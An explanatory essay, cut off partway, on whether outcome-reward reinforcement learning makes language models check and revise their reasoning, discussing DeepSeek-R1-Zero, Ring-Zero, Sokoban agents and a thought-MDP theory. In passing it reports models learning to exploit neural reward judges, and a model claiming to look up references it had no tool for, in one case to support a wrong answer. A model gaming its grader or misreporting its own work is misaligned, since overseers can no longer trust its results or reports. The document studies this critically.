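# Does standard reinforcement learning produce meta-reasoning in language models?

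## What the question asks: meta-reasoning, base models and standard reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Early examples were OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025). A single written chain of thought is called a trace, and these models' traces often include steps that a textbook solution lacks. For example, the model may go back over an earlier line, drop an approach that has stalled, or write that it has checked enough and stop. Developers typically train reasoning models by reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer but not the checking itself. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the reward produced the checking, whether the model could already check its work before this training, and whether the text that looks like checking affects the answer.

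### Monitoring and control

Meta-reasoning is psychologists' term for reasoning about one's own reasoning. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, define it as the monitoring and control of reasoning and problem solving. Object-level processes do the work itself, such as reading a metro map or solving an equation, and meta-level processes monitor and control that work. Monitoring means assessing how well a task will go, is going or has gone. Control means starting, stopping or redirecting effort in response. Ackerman and Thompson compare monitoring and control to a thermostat, which registers a room's temperature and can switch the furnace on or off.

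Their longer example is an engineer designing a bridge, whose judgment at each stage changes what she does next. She judges that she can do it, so she begins. Her first design feels only moderately right, so she works out another. That one is better, but something about it bothers her, and after more thought she realises that it will exceed the budget. She calls a colleague about other materials, finds a combination that works, and is now confident enough to stop.

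Experiments can test for that link. In a common design, people give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels, and then reconsider. When the feeling is weak, they spend longer rethinking and change the answer more often than when it is strong. The feeling counts as monitoring even if it is inaccurate. Answers that come quickly feel right whether or not they are, and some people give answers they are only 20% confident in even when they could reply "I don't know". A student who rechecks every line of every exam out of habit shows less meta-reasoning than one who rechecks only the doubtful lines, even if the habit improves their marks.

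For a language model to meet the definition, some signal in its text or internal activity must track how the reasoning is going and affect what the model writes next. The model doesn't need to have feelings. A reflection marker, a word or phrase such as "wait" that introduces a second look, might be evidence of such a signal or might be a habit like the exam student's. Much of the literature does not separate the two. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no clear definition of metacognition for language models. They found that researchers often use the word for simply reflecting on an output and then revising it, which would cover almost any long reasoning trace.

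### The value of one more step

Artificial intelligence has an older and more exact account of when to keep thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), treated a step of thought as something with a benefit and a price. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write their value of computation as

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b']-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

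where $b$ is what the agent believes now, $c$ is a computation it might perform, $b'$ is what it would believe afterwards, and $U(a)$ is the worth of an action $a$. The bracket holds the improvement in the agent's best option that it can expect from thinking. A further step is worth taking when that improvement exceeds the cost, and when no available step has positive value the agent should stop and act.

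Suppose a solver is 60% sure that an answer is 12 and 40% sure that it is 15, and a right answer earns one point. Answering now earns 0.6 points on average. A check that reveals the right answer would raise this average to 1, so the check is worth doing if the penalty for it is less than 0.4 points. If the solver were already 98% sure, the same check would add only 0.02 points, and the solver should skip it if the penalty were 0.05. A check that could not change the solver's answer would add nothing.

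Some reasoning steps are worth taking only because they make later steps possible. *Learning to select computations* (2017) accounts for this by valuing a computation together with the best continuation after it, minus a penalty for the computation used in the whole sequence. The paper also describes reasoning as a Markov decision process whose actions are computations. Markov decision processes are the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, so under this description, learning when to think is in principle an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

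Computing the exact value of every step is impractical. Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that deciding what to think about also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. Simple approximations have still proved useful, such as policies that limit how far a chess program looks ahead. We therefore shouldn't expect a language model to calculate the value of its next sentence, but we can use the rule to judge whether the model thinks longer where more thought would help and stops where it would not.

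De Sabbata and colleagues apply the rule to language models by treating tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time, as the computations. They reward a chain of thought for its benefit, the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, and subtract a penalty proportional to its length. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a right answer gets the same reward after fifty tokens as after fifty thousand.

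### Why "System 2" is a loose label

Much of the discussion uses different terms, "System 1" and "System 2". They come from dual-process theory in psychology, which holds that people have a fast, automatic and intuitive way of thinking (System 1) and a slow, deliberate one (System 2). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces the modern theory to the 1970s and names the work of Wason and Evans among its first explicit statements. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, presents o1 and R1 as designed to emulate System 2 thinking.

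Evans has since given up the labels, and so has Keith Stanovich, who coined them. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, object that "System 1" and "System 2" suggest exactly two systems in the brain, and they prefer to speak of Type 1 and Type 2 processing. In their account, Type 2 processing is defined by a heavy load on working memory and the ability to reason about a supposition while keeping it separate from what one believes. It is typically slow, but slowness is not part of the definition. They also reject the belief that Type 2 thinking always gives the correct response. So even under the theory the label comes from, a long and slow piece of text proves little.

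Their account also places deliberate thinking and its regulation at different levels. In Stanovich's model, an "algorithmic mind" carries out Type 2 work, while a "reflective mind" holds the goals and dispositions that initiate it, such as a tendency to think at length before responding. Meta-reasoning is closer to the reflective mind. Psychologists measure the algorithmic mind with tests of cognitive ability and the reflective mind with questionnaires about thinking dispositions.

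An algebra problem shows the difference between reasoning and meta-reasoning in a language model. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) asked models for the value of $\frac{(x^2-1)(x+1)}{x^3-x} - \frac{1}{x}$ when $x = \pi$. The versions of GPT-4o and Claude available at the time never got it right when they answered at once. A model told to think step by step factors the numerator and denominator, cancels, subtracts, and arrives at 1. This reasoning is deliberate, serial and effective, but it includes no visible meta-reasoning, because the model doesn't express doubt, check its work or choose between methods.

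Larger comparisons have found similar results. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) looked for 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science in about 192,000 traces from 18 models and in 1,346 records of people thinking aloud. The models showed nearly every element, but differed from people in when they used the elements and how they checked the results. Most often, they began constructing a solution before setting out the problem. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested models on questions about what other people believe, similarly criticizes reasoning models for usually running in one fixed mode, without adjusting their effort to the difficulty of the case.

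### From predicting text to earning a reward

Developers build a reasoning model in stages, starting with pretraining. They adjust a neural network to give a high probability to each next token in an enormous body of text, by minimising the sum of $-\log p(y_{t+1}\mid y_{\le t})$. Any habits of checking and backtracking that the model acquires at this stage come from people who wrote theirs down, and Xiang and colleagues think that few people do. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that pivots from point to point in a finite set. The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it, mostly by experimenting with pictures, while others spent their time on standard geometric constructions. The solution is widely available online, but accounts of how the standard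 constructions fail are rare. If that holds generally, pretraining text contains the results of reasoning but little of the search that led to them.

Many developers add mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data that is often rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The model at the end of pretraining is the base model. "Base" means only that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning have not started, and the model may already have been trained on much careful problem-solving. Some developers then fine-tune it to imitate traces, which are chains of thought written by another model or a person.

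Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, treating each answer as a sequence of actions. Each action is the choice of the next token, given the question and everything the model has written so far. The model's probabilities over tokens are its policy, the rule by which it acts. After the last token, the model receives a single reward, typically 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. Policy-gradient training then raises the probability of the actions in answers that did well and lowers it in answers that did badly. Standard reinforcement learning here means policy-gradient training on the model's own answers with an outcome reward and at most a small bonus for format. Zero RL is the same procedure started directly from a base model, with no fine-tuning on worked reasoning first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case.

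A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm scores each one against the rest of its group. The score, or advantage, of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

and every token in the answer receives the same advantage. (The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalises drift away from a reference model.)

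If two answers in a group of eight are right, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433=+1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. A right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are right. If only one of the eight were right, it would get +2.65.

Every step in a right answer gets +1.73, even a pointless detour, and a sound check gets −0.58 if the answer goes wrong on its last line. Only repetition over many samples separates useful steps from useless ones. Suppose that one of the right answers and three of the wrong ones contain a recheck. The total for the recheck is then $1.73-3\times0.58$, which is zero up to rounding. If both right answers and two wrong ones contain it, the total is about +2.3. As a first approximation, GRPO makes a behaviour more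 frequent when the answers that contain it are right more often than the group as a whole, whether or not the behaviour caused the success.

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training also does not directly reinforce a behaviour that appears in none of the sampled answers, however useful it would have been.

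### Three meanings of "give rise to"

Because standard reinforcement learning depends on what the model already samples, much of the evidence concerns repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p=0.02$, it succeeds 2% of the time in one attempt but 87% of the time in a hundred. If training raises $p$ to 0.6, success in one attempt rises thirtyfold, but success in a hundred rises only from 87% to almost 100%, because the model could usually find the solution in that many attempts before training.

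This is sharpening, in which training makes answers that the base model already sometimes gives more frequent. Discovery means reaching solutions or strategies the base model would practically never sample. Sharpening is easier with GRPO. At $p=0.02$, about 15% of groups of eight contain a right answer to learn from. At one in a million, almost none do, and a model would have to reach the answer indirectly, through habits learned on easier problems.

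The claim that reinforcement learning produces meta-reasoning could mean that training creates the behaviour, that it makes the behaviour frequent, or that it selects among answers. Training creates backtracking if the base model practically never backtracks and the trained model does. It makes backtracking frequent if the base model backtracks occasionally and the trained model does so routinely. Selection is the weakest of the three claims. It means that the base model already writes complete correct answers, including the checks, among many worse ones, and training makes those answers more likely, so the trained model solves nothing that enough sampling from the base model would have missed.

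A count of reflection markers might look the same whether training made checking frequent or only selected answers that contain it. Testing on hard problems can distinguish the two. If a problem can be solved only by backtracking at three separate points, a base model that backtracks 5% of the time at each point will solve it once in 8,000 attempts, while a trained model that backtracks 80% of the time will solve it in about half. The base model could already backtrack at each point, but it backtracked at all three so rarely that the solution was practically out of reach.

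Researchers hold four main views. The first is that rewarding correct answers is enough to produce meta-reasoning, because checking and backtracking help a capable base model get answers right, so training reinforces them. The second is that this reward is enough only if earlier training has left the model already showing these behaviours at a useful rate. The third is that training selects from what the base model already does and adds no new reasoning ability. The fourth, represented by Xiang and colleagues, is that rewarding only the final answer is not enough, and that a model learns to explore and recover from failed approaches only through training designed for that purpose.

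## The view that rewarding correct answers is enough

Some researchers think that a capable base model can learn meta-reasoning from an outcome reward alone, without being shown how to check its work, because training will reinforce any checking that helps it get answers right.

On this view, training a model on worked solutions might even hurt. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that the solutions people write for training often leave out reflection and verification, so a model that imitates them may never learn to explore. Xiang and colleagues make a similar complaint about published mathematics, but conclude that models need training designed to teach the search it leaves out. Guo and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, instead dropped the worked solutions and let the model develop its own way of solving problems.

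### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek announced the result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in January 2025 and described it again that September in a Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The team trained it by zero RL, using GRPO, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The prompt template contains instructions to reason first and then answer, with each part in its own tags, but it doesn't mention checking, backtracking or trying a second method. Guo and colleagues kept it this bare to see what the model would develop by itself.

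The reward gives equal weight to correctness and format. A program checks correctness by comparing a mathematical answer with the reference or by running the model's code on test cases. GRPO compares answers within a group, so once every answer has the right format, the format points cancel out and only correctness matters. The team avoided using a neural network to judge quality because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

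The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the team took the most common answer across many attempts. On MATH, a problem set graded by difficulty, accuracy soon levelled off at 90–95% on the easier levels and climbed from about 55% to 90% on the hardest. The model also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad held after the base model's data ends, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of these results.

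Traces also became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. To track reflection, the team asked three experts for words that signal it and counted ten of them, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", throughout training. The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

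Guo and colleagues call this sudden increase an "aha moment" and illustrate it with a trace from partway through training. In the trace, the model is trying to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, where $a>1$. It squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It starts again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues conclude that a developer can supply the right incentives and leave the model to work out the strategies.

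The famous trace is weaker evidence than it is often taken to be. The algebra the model abandons is correct, and after the pause it starts squaring both sides again. The hard part of the problem is discarding the false solutions that squaring introduces, and the printed excerpt ends before the model gets there. The word count is better evidence because it covers the whole run. But longer traces contain more of every word, and two of the ten words counted, "but" and "however", have many uses besides reflection. The burst of "wait" also roughly coincides with step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Length and accuracy both jumped at that point, so some of the late increase in the word count may come from the higher limit.

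The better-known traces of R1 don't help settle this. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how R1 was trained by alternating fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a more conversational style, a language model produced more in the same style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned on the results. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues warn that R1's vivid style mostly reflects their engineering. But R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, only about two points above R1-Zero, so zero RL had already produced nearly all of the gain.

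OpenAI had made a similar claim four months before DeepSeek. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and change approach when the current one isn't working. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o, and its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI did not publish the training recipe or the raw chains of thought, so outsiders can't tell whether o1 had seen worked examples of reflection before the reinforcement learning began, or whether the reward covered anything besides the final answer.

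### Ring-Zero, at a trillion parameters

In July 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues at Renmin University of China, Ant Group and Tsinghua University reported a similar experiment on a larger model in *Ring-Zero*. They applied zero RL to a base model with a trillion parameters and, for comparison, to a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family. An answer earns one point for being correct and one for following the format. Simple rules check the answers to the early questions. Later questions have answers that can take several valid forms, so another language model compares each response with the reference answer. The model writes 16 responses per question. The length limit for each response starts at about 4,000 tokens and doubles every 800 steps until it reaches 64,000.

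After this first stage, the trillion-parameter model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME and the smaller model 65.3%. The leading models Tang and colleagues list for comparison scored 89.8% to 98.3%. The larger model also learned faster, reaching 83.3% on the 2025 exam after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 63.5% after 5,200.

Further stages took the larger model to 92.5% on the 2026 exam, but the earlier 84.2% is the figure that bears on whether reward is enough. In the later stages, the team collected the model's shortest correct traces, had the model identify and remove redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened traces before doing more reinforcement learning. Although the traces came from the model itself, it was now learning partly from demonstrations that the team had selected for brevity.

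Tang and colleagues report that the larger model developed five behaviours without being directly rewarded for them. They call these self-verification, parallel reasoning, structured formatting, context anxiety and anthropomorphism, and they include excerpts showing each.

In the example of self-verification, the model calculates the volume of liquid 2 feet deep in a cylindrical tank lying on its side, 20 feet long and 8 feet across. It finds the volume by integration, compares it with a general formula for such tanks, and then rechecks the integral. Both methods give $\frac{320\pi}{3}-80\sqrt{3}$ cubic feet, which is correct. In the example of structured formatting, the model divides its work into numbered steps. In one useful step, it tests the moment generating function it derived by confirming that the formula equals 1 when both arguments are zero, as it must.

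Parallel reasoning means trying several methods within one trace and answering when they agree. In the printed example, a bride at a church entrance steps forward for each red rose and back for each white one, with ten of each in random order. The model's output gives a probability of 10/11 that she enters and claims that several approaches and some small cases agree. That is correct if she enters as soon as she is one step forward. But at the start of the excerpt, she must get ten steps forward to enter, which would require all ten red roses to come first, a chance of 1 in 184,756. The excerpt doesn't show where the condition changed, or whether the model detected the conflict.

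"Context anxiety" is the most interesting of the five for meta-reasoning because it involves deciding to stop. Tang and colleagues describe the model abandoning a long derivation and guessing as it nears what it takes to be its token limit. In their example, the model is counting the triangles in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal drawn. It mentions the time it has spent, says it is making an educated guess, and answers 20, which counts only the smallest triangles. The correct count is 110, since any two of the 11 grid points on the diagonal are corners of two triangles.

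Guessing makes sense under this reward because a response that overruns the limit earns nothing, while a finished guess earns the format point and perhaps the accuracy point. An outcome reward alone does not penalize length, but a length cap does, and the whole penalty applies at the limit. Training plausibly taught the model to guess before it runs out of room. To confirm that the model is monitoring its budget, we would need to check whether such remarks cluster near the limit and shift when the limit changes. A single excerpt can't show this, and the model may have learned to write such sentences from forum posts.

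The remaining behaviour, anthropomorphism, covers remarks such as "brain fart" about a possible error, "wing it" before a guess, and "genius" in praise of an idea. Some of these could accompany real monitoring. In the "wing it" example, the model spends several sentences on a badly worded question, concludes that it probably contains a mistake, and settles for what seems to be the intended answer.

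Tang and colleagues see all this as a case of the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computation tend to overtake hand-designed ones. They found that their 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to produce structured formatting and self-verification, while their trillion-parameter model didn't. Supporters of the view can take this to mean that scale replaces special rewards, but it also means that rewarding correct answers was not enough for the smaller model, at least to get the behaviour its developers wanted. The view's central claim therefore depends heavily on what counts as a "capable base model", and it's unclear whether the larger model succeeded because of its size or because it had retained more examples of checking from its pretraining.

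### Planning in agents without pretraining

Game-playing agents are a better test of whether reward can create deliberation from nothing than language models, which have been trained on a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. One bad push can make a level unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps.

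Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning that the agents had no explicit model of how the game works and no built-in procedure for searching through future moves. Their best-performing design passes the board through the same layers three times before each move, which allows some computation without specifying how to use it. It solved 99% of levels it had not trained on.

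Guez and colleagues then made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, so any benefit had to come from the extra computation. Performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. When agents trained on levels with four boxes were tested on levels with seven, their performance fell by only 3.5%.

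A large collection of learned rules of thumb might also produce behaviour that looks like planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of the same design. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. Probes given the agent's internal activity were far more accurate than probes given only the board, so the agent had already computed something about its own future moves.

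When Bush and colleagues drew these predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and often several grew at once. In some levels the agent first extended an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate.

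A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the agent's plans to see whether its behaviour would change too. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the pattern that the probe associates with "never" to the agent's activity along the short route, and added the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar strength. Redirecting a box in the same way worked in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. The box result was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5%. Across the first 50 million steps of training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time as its plans became readable.

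This is good evidence that reward can create a process that builds, evaluates and revises plans, even in a network that has never seen an example of a person planning. Bush and colleagues compare it with the self-correction in DeepSeek-R1. But the agent's training was much more favourable than a language model's. In Guez and colleagues' set-up, an agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it gets onto a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off and a small amount for every step. The agent therefore gets partial credit long before it can finish a level, and the step penalty discourages it from wasting time. Bush and colleagues trained their agent in a similar way for 250 million steps on a single game.

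The agent also has less control over its thinking than the comparison suggests. It runs three passes per move whatever the position, and the researchers imposed the extra pauses in these experiments. Dropping a blocked route resembles monitoring and control, but the tests do not show that the agent judges when a position needs more thought. Bush and colleagues found some signs of planning in one other game and one other type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

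### How much the recipe and the pretraining contribute

R1-Zero and the first stage of Ring-Zero are both standard reinforcement learning in the sense used here. Neither recipe rewards a model for checking or backtracking. But Tang and colleagues deliberately made long and unusual reasoning more likely through other choices in Ring-Zero's recipe.

The clearest example is the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Tang and colleagues add up the contributions of all tokens without dividing by the length of the answer. With the same advantage, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens contributes ten times as many terms to the update as one of 1,000. They chose this because base models tend to write short answers and they wanted longer ones. When they divided by length instead on the smaller model, answers stayed about as long as before. The growth in answer length in Ring-Zero is therefore partly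 a result of the loss, so it isn't evidence that the model discovered the value of thinking longer. Longer answers also leave more room for the model to recheck its work, whether or not rechecking helps.

Another choice is how to treat rare tokens. Common versions of policy-gradient training drop a token's contribution once its probability has moved too far in a single update. Tang and colleagues limit the contribution but keep it, because a rare token may begin an unconventional approach that the base model hardly ever tries. On the smaller model, this method learned faster than GRPO but was more likely to become unstable. A supporter of the view could fairly reply that none of this teaches the model when to check or what to look for. But these choices affect how readily training picks up a rare behaviour. If reflection doesn't appear under one recipe, reward might still be able to produce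 it, and if it appears under another, the reward may not be the only cause.

The excerpts from Ring-Zero show that the trained model can write a check or compare methods, but the claim that these behaviours emerged requires a comparison with the base model. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of where the word "wait" in reasoning traces comes from, notes that Ring-Zero reports self-verification without giving the base model's rate of the marker. A better test would sample the base model and several stages of training on the same questions and measure how often each behaviour occurs. R1-Zero's word counts partly do this, since they follow a whole run. They also show that reflective words were present at the start, because a fivefold rise requires a starting count above zero. Other researchers have since found self-reflection in samples from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

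Some of the model's output also clearly imitates human writing. In the tank problem the model writes that it is looking up similar problems, and in the triangle problem that it has found a reference to one, but the training recipe gives it no search tool. The tank formula it "looks up" is correct, so the step still works as a check from memory. The triangle reference comes after the model has guessed 20, and only supports that wrong answer. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model's swearing and other emotional remarks come from internet forums and other records of people thinking aloud in the pretraining data. If so, the model may have learned the habit of checking from the same text.

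Tang and colleagues accept a large role for pretraining. They report that training at first widened the range of problems the model could solve, but they think it did so by unlocking abilities dormant in the base model. They call the base model's knowledge and stock of patterns a "rigid upper bound" that reinforcement learning can't fundamentally exceed, and say that this training can't invent a proof technique missing from the pretraining data. This seems too strong as a general claim about reinforcement learning, because the Sokoban agents learned to plan without pretraining. It may still be right for language models, which get far fewer attempts and no partial credit.

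Guo and colleagues say something similar about R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. It did not deliberately add synthetic text, but some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a large amount of mathematics and code, and they say it therefore contained many traces of reasoning. In their account, this exposure allows the base model to produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning then identifies and strengthens the good ones. This is compatible with the view that reward is enough, if that view claims only that a capable base model needs no further demonstrations. But the view then depends heavily on what the base model must already be able to do before the reward has anything useful to strengthen.

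## The view that reward is enough only from the right starting point

On this view, rewarding correct answers can produce useful reasoning, but only if the model already does something useful occasionally and the training problems are easy enough for the reward to reinforce it. Much of the support comes from theorems about simplified descriptions of learning. Researchers have then looked for the same effects in small networks and language models.

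### Why an agent would ever think

An agent that learns from reward has no obvious reason to think, because a thought brings no reward, doesn't change the world and takes time. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) asked when model-free reinforcement learning would favour thinking anyway.

They extend the Markov decision process to a "thought MDP", in which the agent has an environment state $s$, such as a position on a board, and a thought state $\tau$, which represents what it has in mind. At each step it takes either an environment action, which can change $s$ but not $\tau$ and may earn a reward, or a thought action, which changes only $\tau$ and earns no reward. The policy depends on both $s$ and $\tau$, so a thought can change what the agent does next. Each step of either kind multiplies the value of later rewards by a discount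 factor $\gamma < 1$. Rewards are never negative, because an agent facing only penalties could put them off by thinking forever.

In a language model, the environment actions are the tokens in the graded answer. The thought actions are the tokens that the grader discards, and the thought state is the discarded text so far.

The first result is that an optimal policy never thinks. Suppose an optimal policy took $k$ thoughts in some state before acting. It can't think forever, because it would then earn nothing. A policy that behaved from the start as this one does after the $k$ thoughts would collect the same rewards $k$ steps sooner. With a discount, rewards are worth more when they come sooner, so the original policy was not optimal.

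So why would an agent learn to think at all? Hanna and Corrado's answer is that an agent in training doesn't have an optimal policy yet. They analyse policy iteration, an idealised procedure that alternates between two steps. It works out how much reward the current policy earns from every state, and then it improves the policy by choosing, in each state, the first move that would be worth most if the old policy took over afterwards. The worth of a move $x$ is

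$$q_\pi(s,\tau,x)=\begin{cases} r(s,x)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v_\pi(s',\tau)] & \text{if } x \text{ is an environment action}\\ \gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') & \text{if } x \text{ is a thought leading to } \tau'\end{cases}$$

where $v_\pi$ is the value of a state under the old policy $\pi$, $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next environment state. Their main theorem follows almost directly. If the agent used to act in some state and the improvement step makes it think there instead, then the old policy must do better from the new thought state than from the old one: $v_\pi(s,\tau')>v_\pi(s,\tau)$.

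Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the best the agent can get by acting now is 0.3, and the old policy would get 0.6 if it started acting after one thought. Thinking is then worth $0.9\times0.6=0.54$, so the agent learns to think. If the thought led to a state worth only 0.32, thinking would be worth 0.288 and the agent would act at once. It would also act at once if the thought didn't change its behaviour, because thinking would then be worth only 0.27. The agent therefore learns to think only when thinking switches it to a way of acting that its policy already contains and that is better by enough to outweigh the discount.

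The same comparison determines when to stop thinking. After the first thought in the example, a second is worthwhile only if it leads to a state worth more than $0.6/0.9$, or about 0.67. This resembles Russell and Wefald's value of computation, with the discount as the penalty for each step.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate how thinking can appear and then disappear, using an agent on a line of ten positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Under its initial policy, the agent always walks away from the goal in one thought state and walks towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent starts in the bad thought state, switches to the good one by thinking, and walks to the goal. After four rounds it thinks first only when it is far from the goal, and after ten rounds it never thinks.

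Policy iteration considers every possible move, but a language model learns only from the moves it samples. Hanna and Corrado therefore add a result about exploration for problems where the agent is rewarded only at a goal. Suppose an agent has at least a 1% chance of reaching the goal without thinking, and at least a 20% chance from a better thought state. If it enters that state at least 10% of the time, thinking gives it at least a 2% chance of success, which makes the reward easier to find. If it enters the state only 1% of the time, this route gives 0.2%, and the result no longer guarantees that thinking helps. The starting policy therefore has to contain a useful thought state and reach it often enough.

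### Tests with addition and a small grid

To see whether language models meet the theorem's condition, Hanna and Corrado asked eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to add five four-digit numbers. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other added intermediate sums after it. The intermediate sums raised every model's accuracy, from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0% to 49% for Llama-2-7b. The smallest gain was for Tulu-2-7b, from 0.3% to 28.5%.

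However, the models didn't work out the intermediate sums themselves. The sample prompt in the appendix starts with 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, rewrites this as 8599 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, and continues until only 20018 + 6850 is left. The prompt therefore includes the results of three of the four additions, and the model only has to do the last one. The test shows that correct working in a model's context makes a correct answer much more likely, which the theorem requires, but it doesn't show that the models would produce that working. They were free to write out their own steps in the version without the intermediate sums, and their low scores on it suggest that they seldom did so successfully.

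Hanna and Corrado also did not train any of the language models. They predict that reinforcement learning would make thinking more common in them, and cite DeepSeek-R1 as a case where this happened.

Hanna and Corrado trained agents in a much simpler world, a grid of 25 squares. The agents could move in four directions or output the letter A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. In pretraining, a transformer learned to imitate a player that switched at random between outputting A and heading for the bottom right corner, and outputting B and heading for the top left. The transformer therefore learned to associate A and B with different routes. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it a new task, visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

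Hanna and Corrado compared four agents, which differed in whether they were pretrained and whether they could output letters. The pretrained agent that could output letters learned much faster than the others. Both agents without pretraining learned nothing, because they reached the reward too rarely to learn from it. The pretrained agent without letters learned, but slowly. This surprised Hanna and Corrado, who found that movements could serve the same purpose as letters. For example, after two or three moves down, the agent tended to keep heading for the bottom right corner.

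The successful agent learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. Letters fell from about 30% of its moves at first to about 15%, or roughly two per episode, by the end. An optimal policy would output no letters, so thinking can persist after training even where it is in principle only a temporary aid.

This demonstrates the theory cleanly, but Hanna and Corrado built the useful thoughts into the pretraining. They confirmed beforehand that making the agent output A and then B at the right moments raised its chance of success. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary text gives language models equally convenient ways to trigger their own abilities.

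*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning (2025)* makes the dependence on pretraining data more precise for one task, parity, which means deciding whether a string of $d$ bits contains an odd number of ones. The pretraining data mix short answers with rarer long answers that include the intermediate steps. In a simplified setting, a model pretrained on this mix and then trained with reinforcement learning can learn parity efficiently as long as the share of long answers is not exponentially small in $d$.

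### Following a chain one step at a time

Hanna and Corrado treat thinking as something a good enough policy can do without. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can't solve without thinking.

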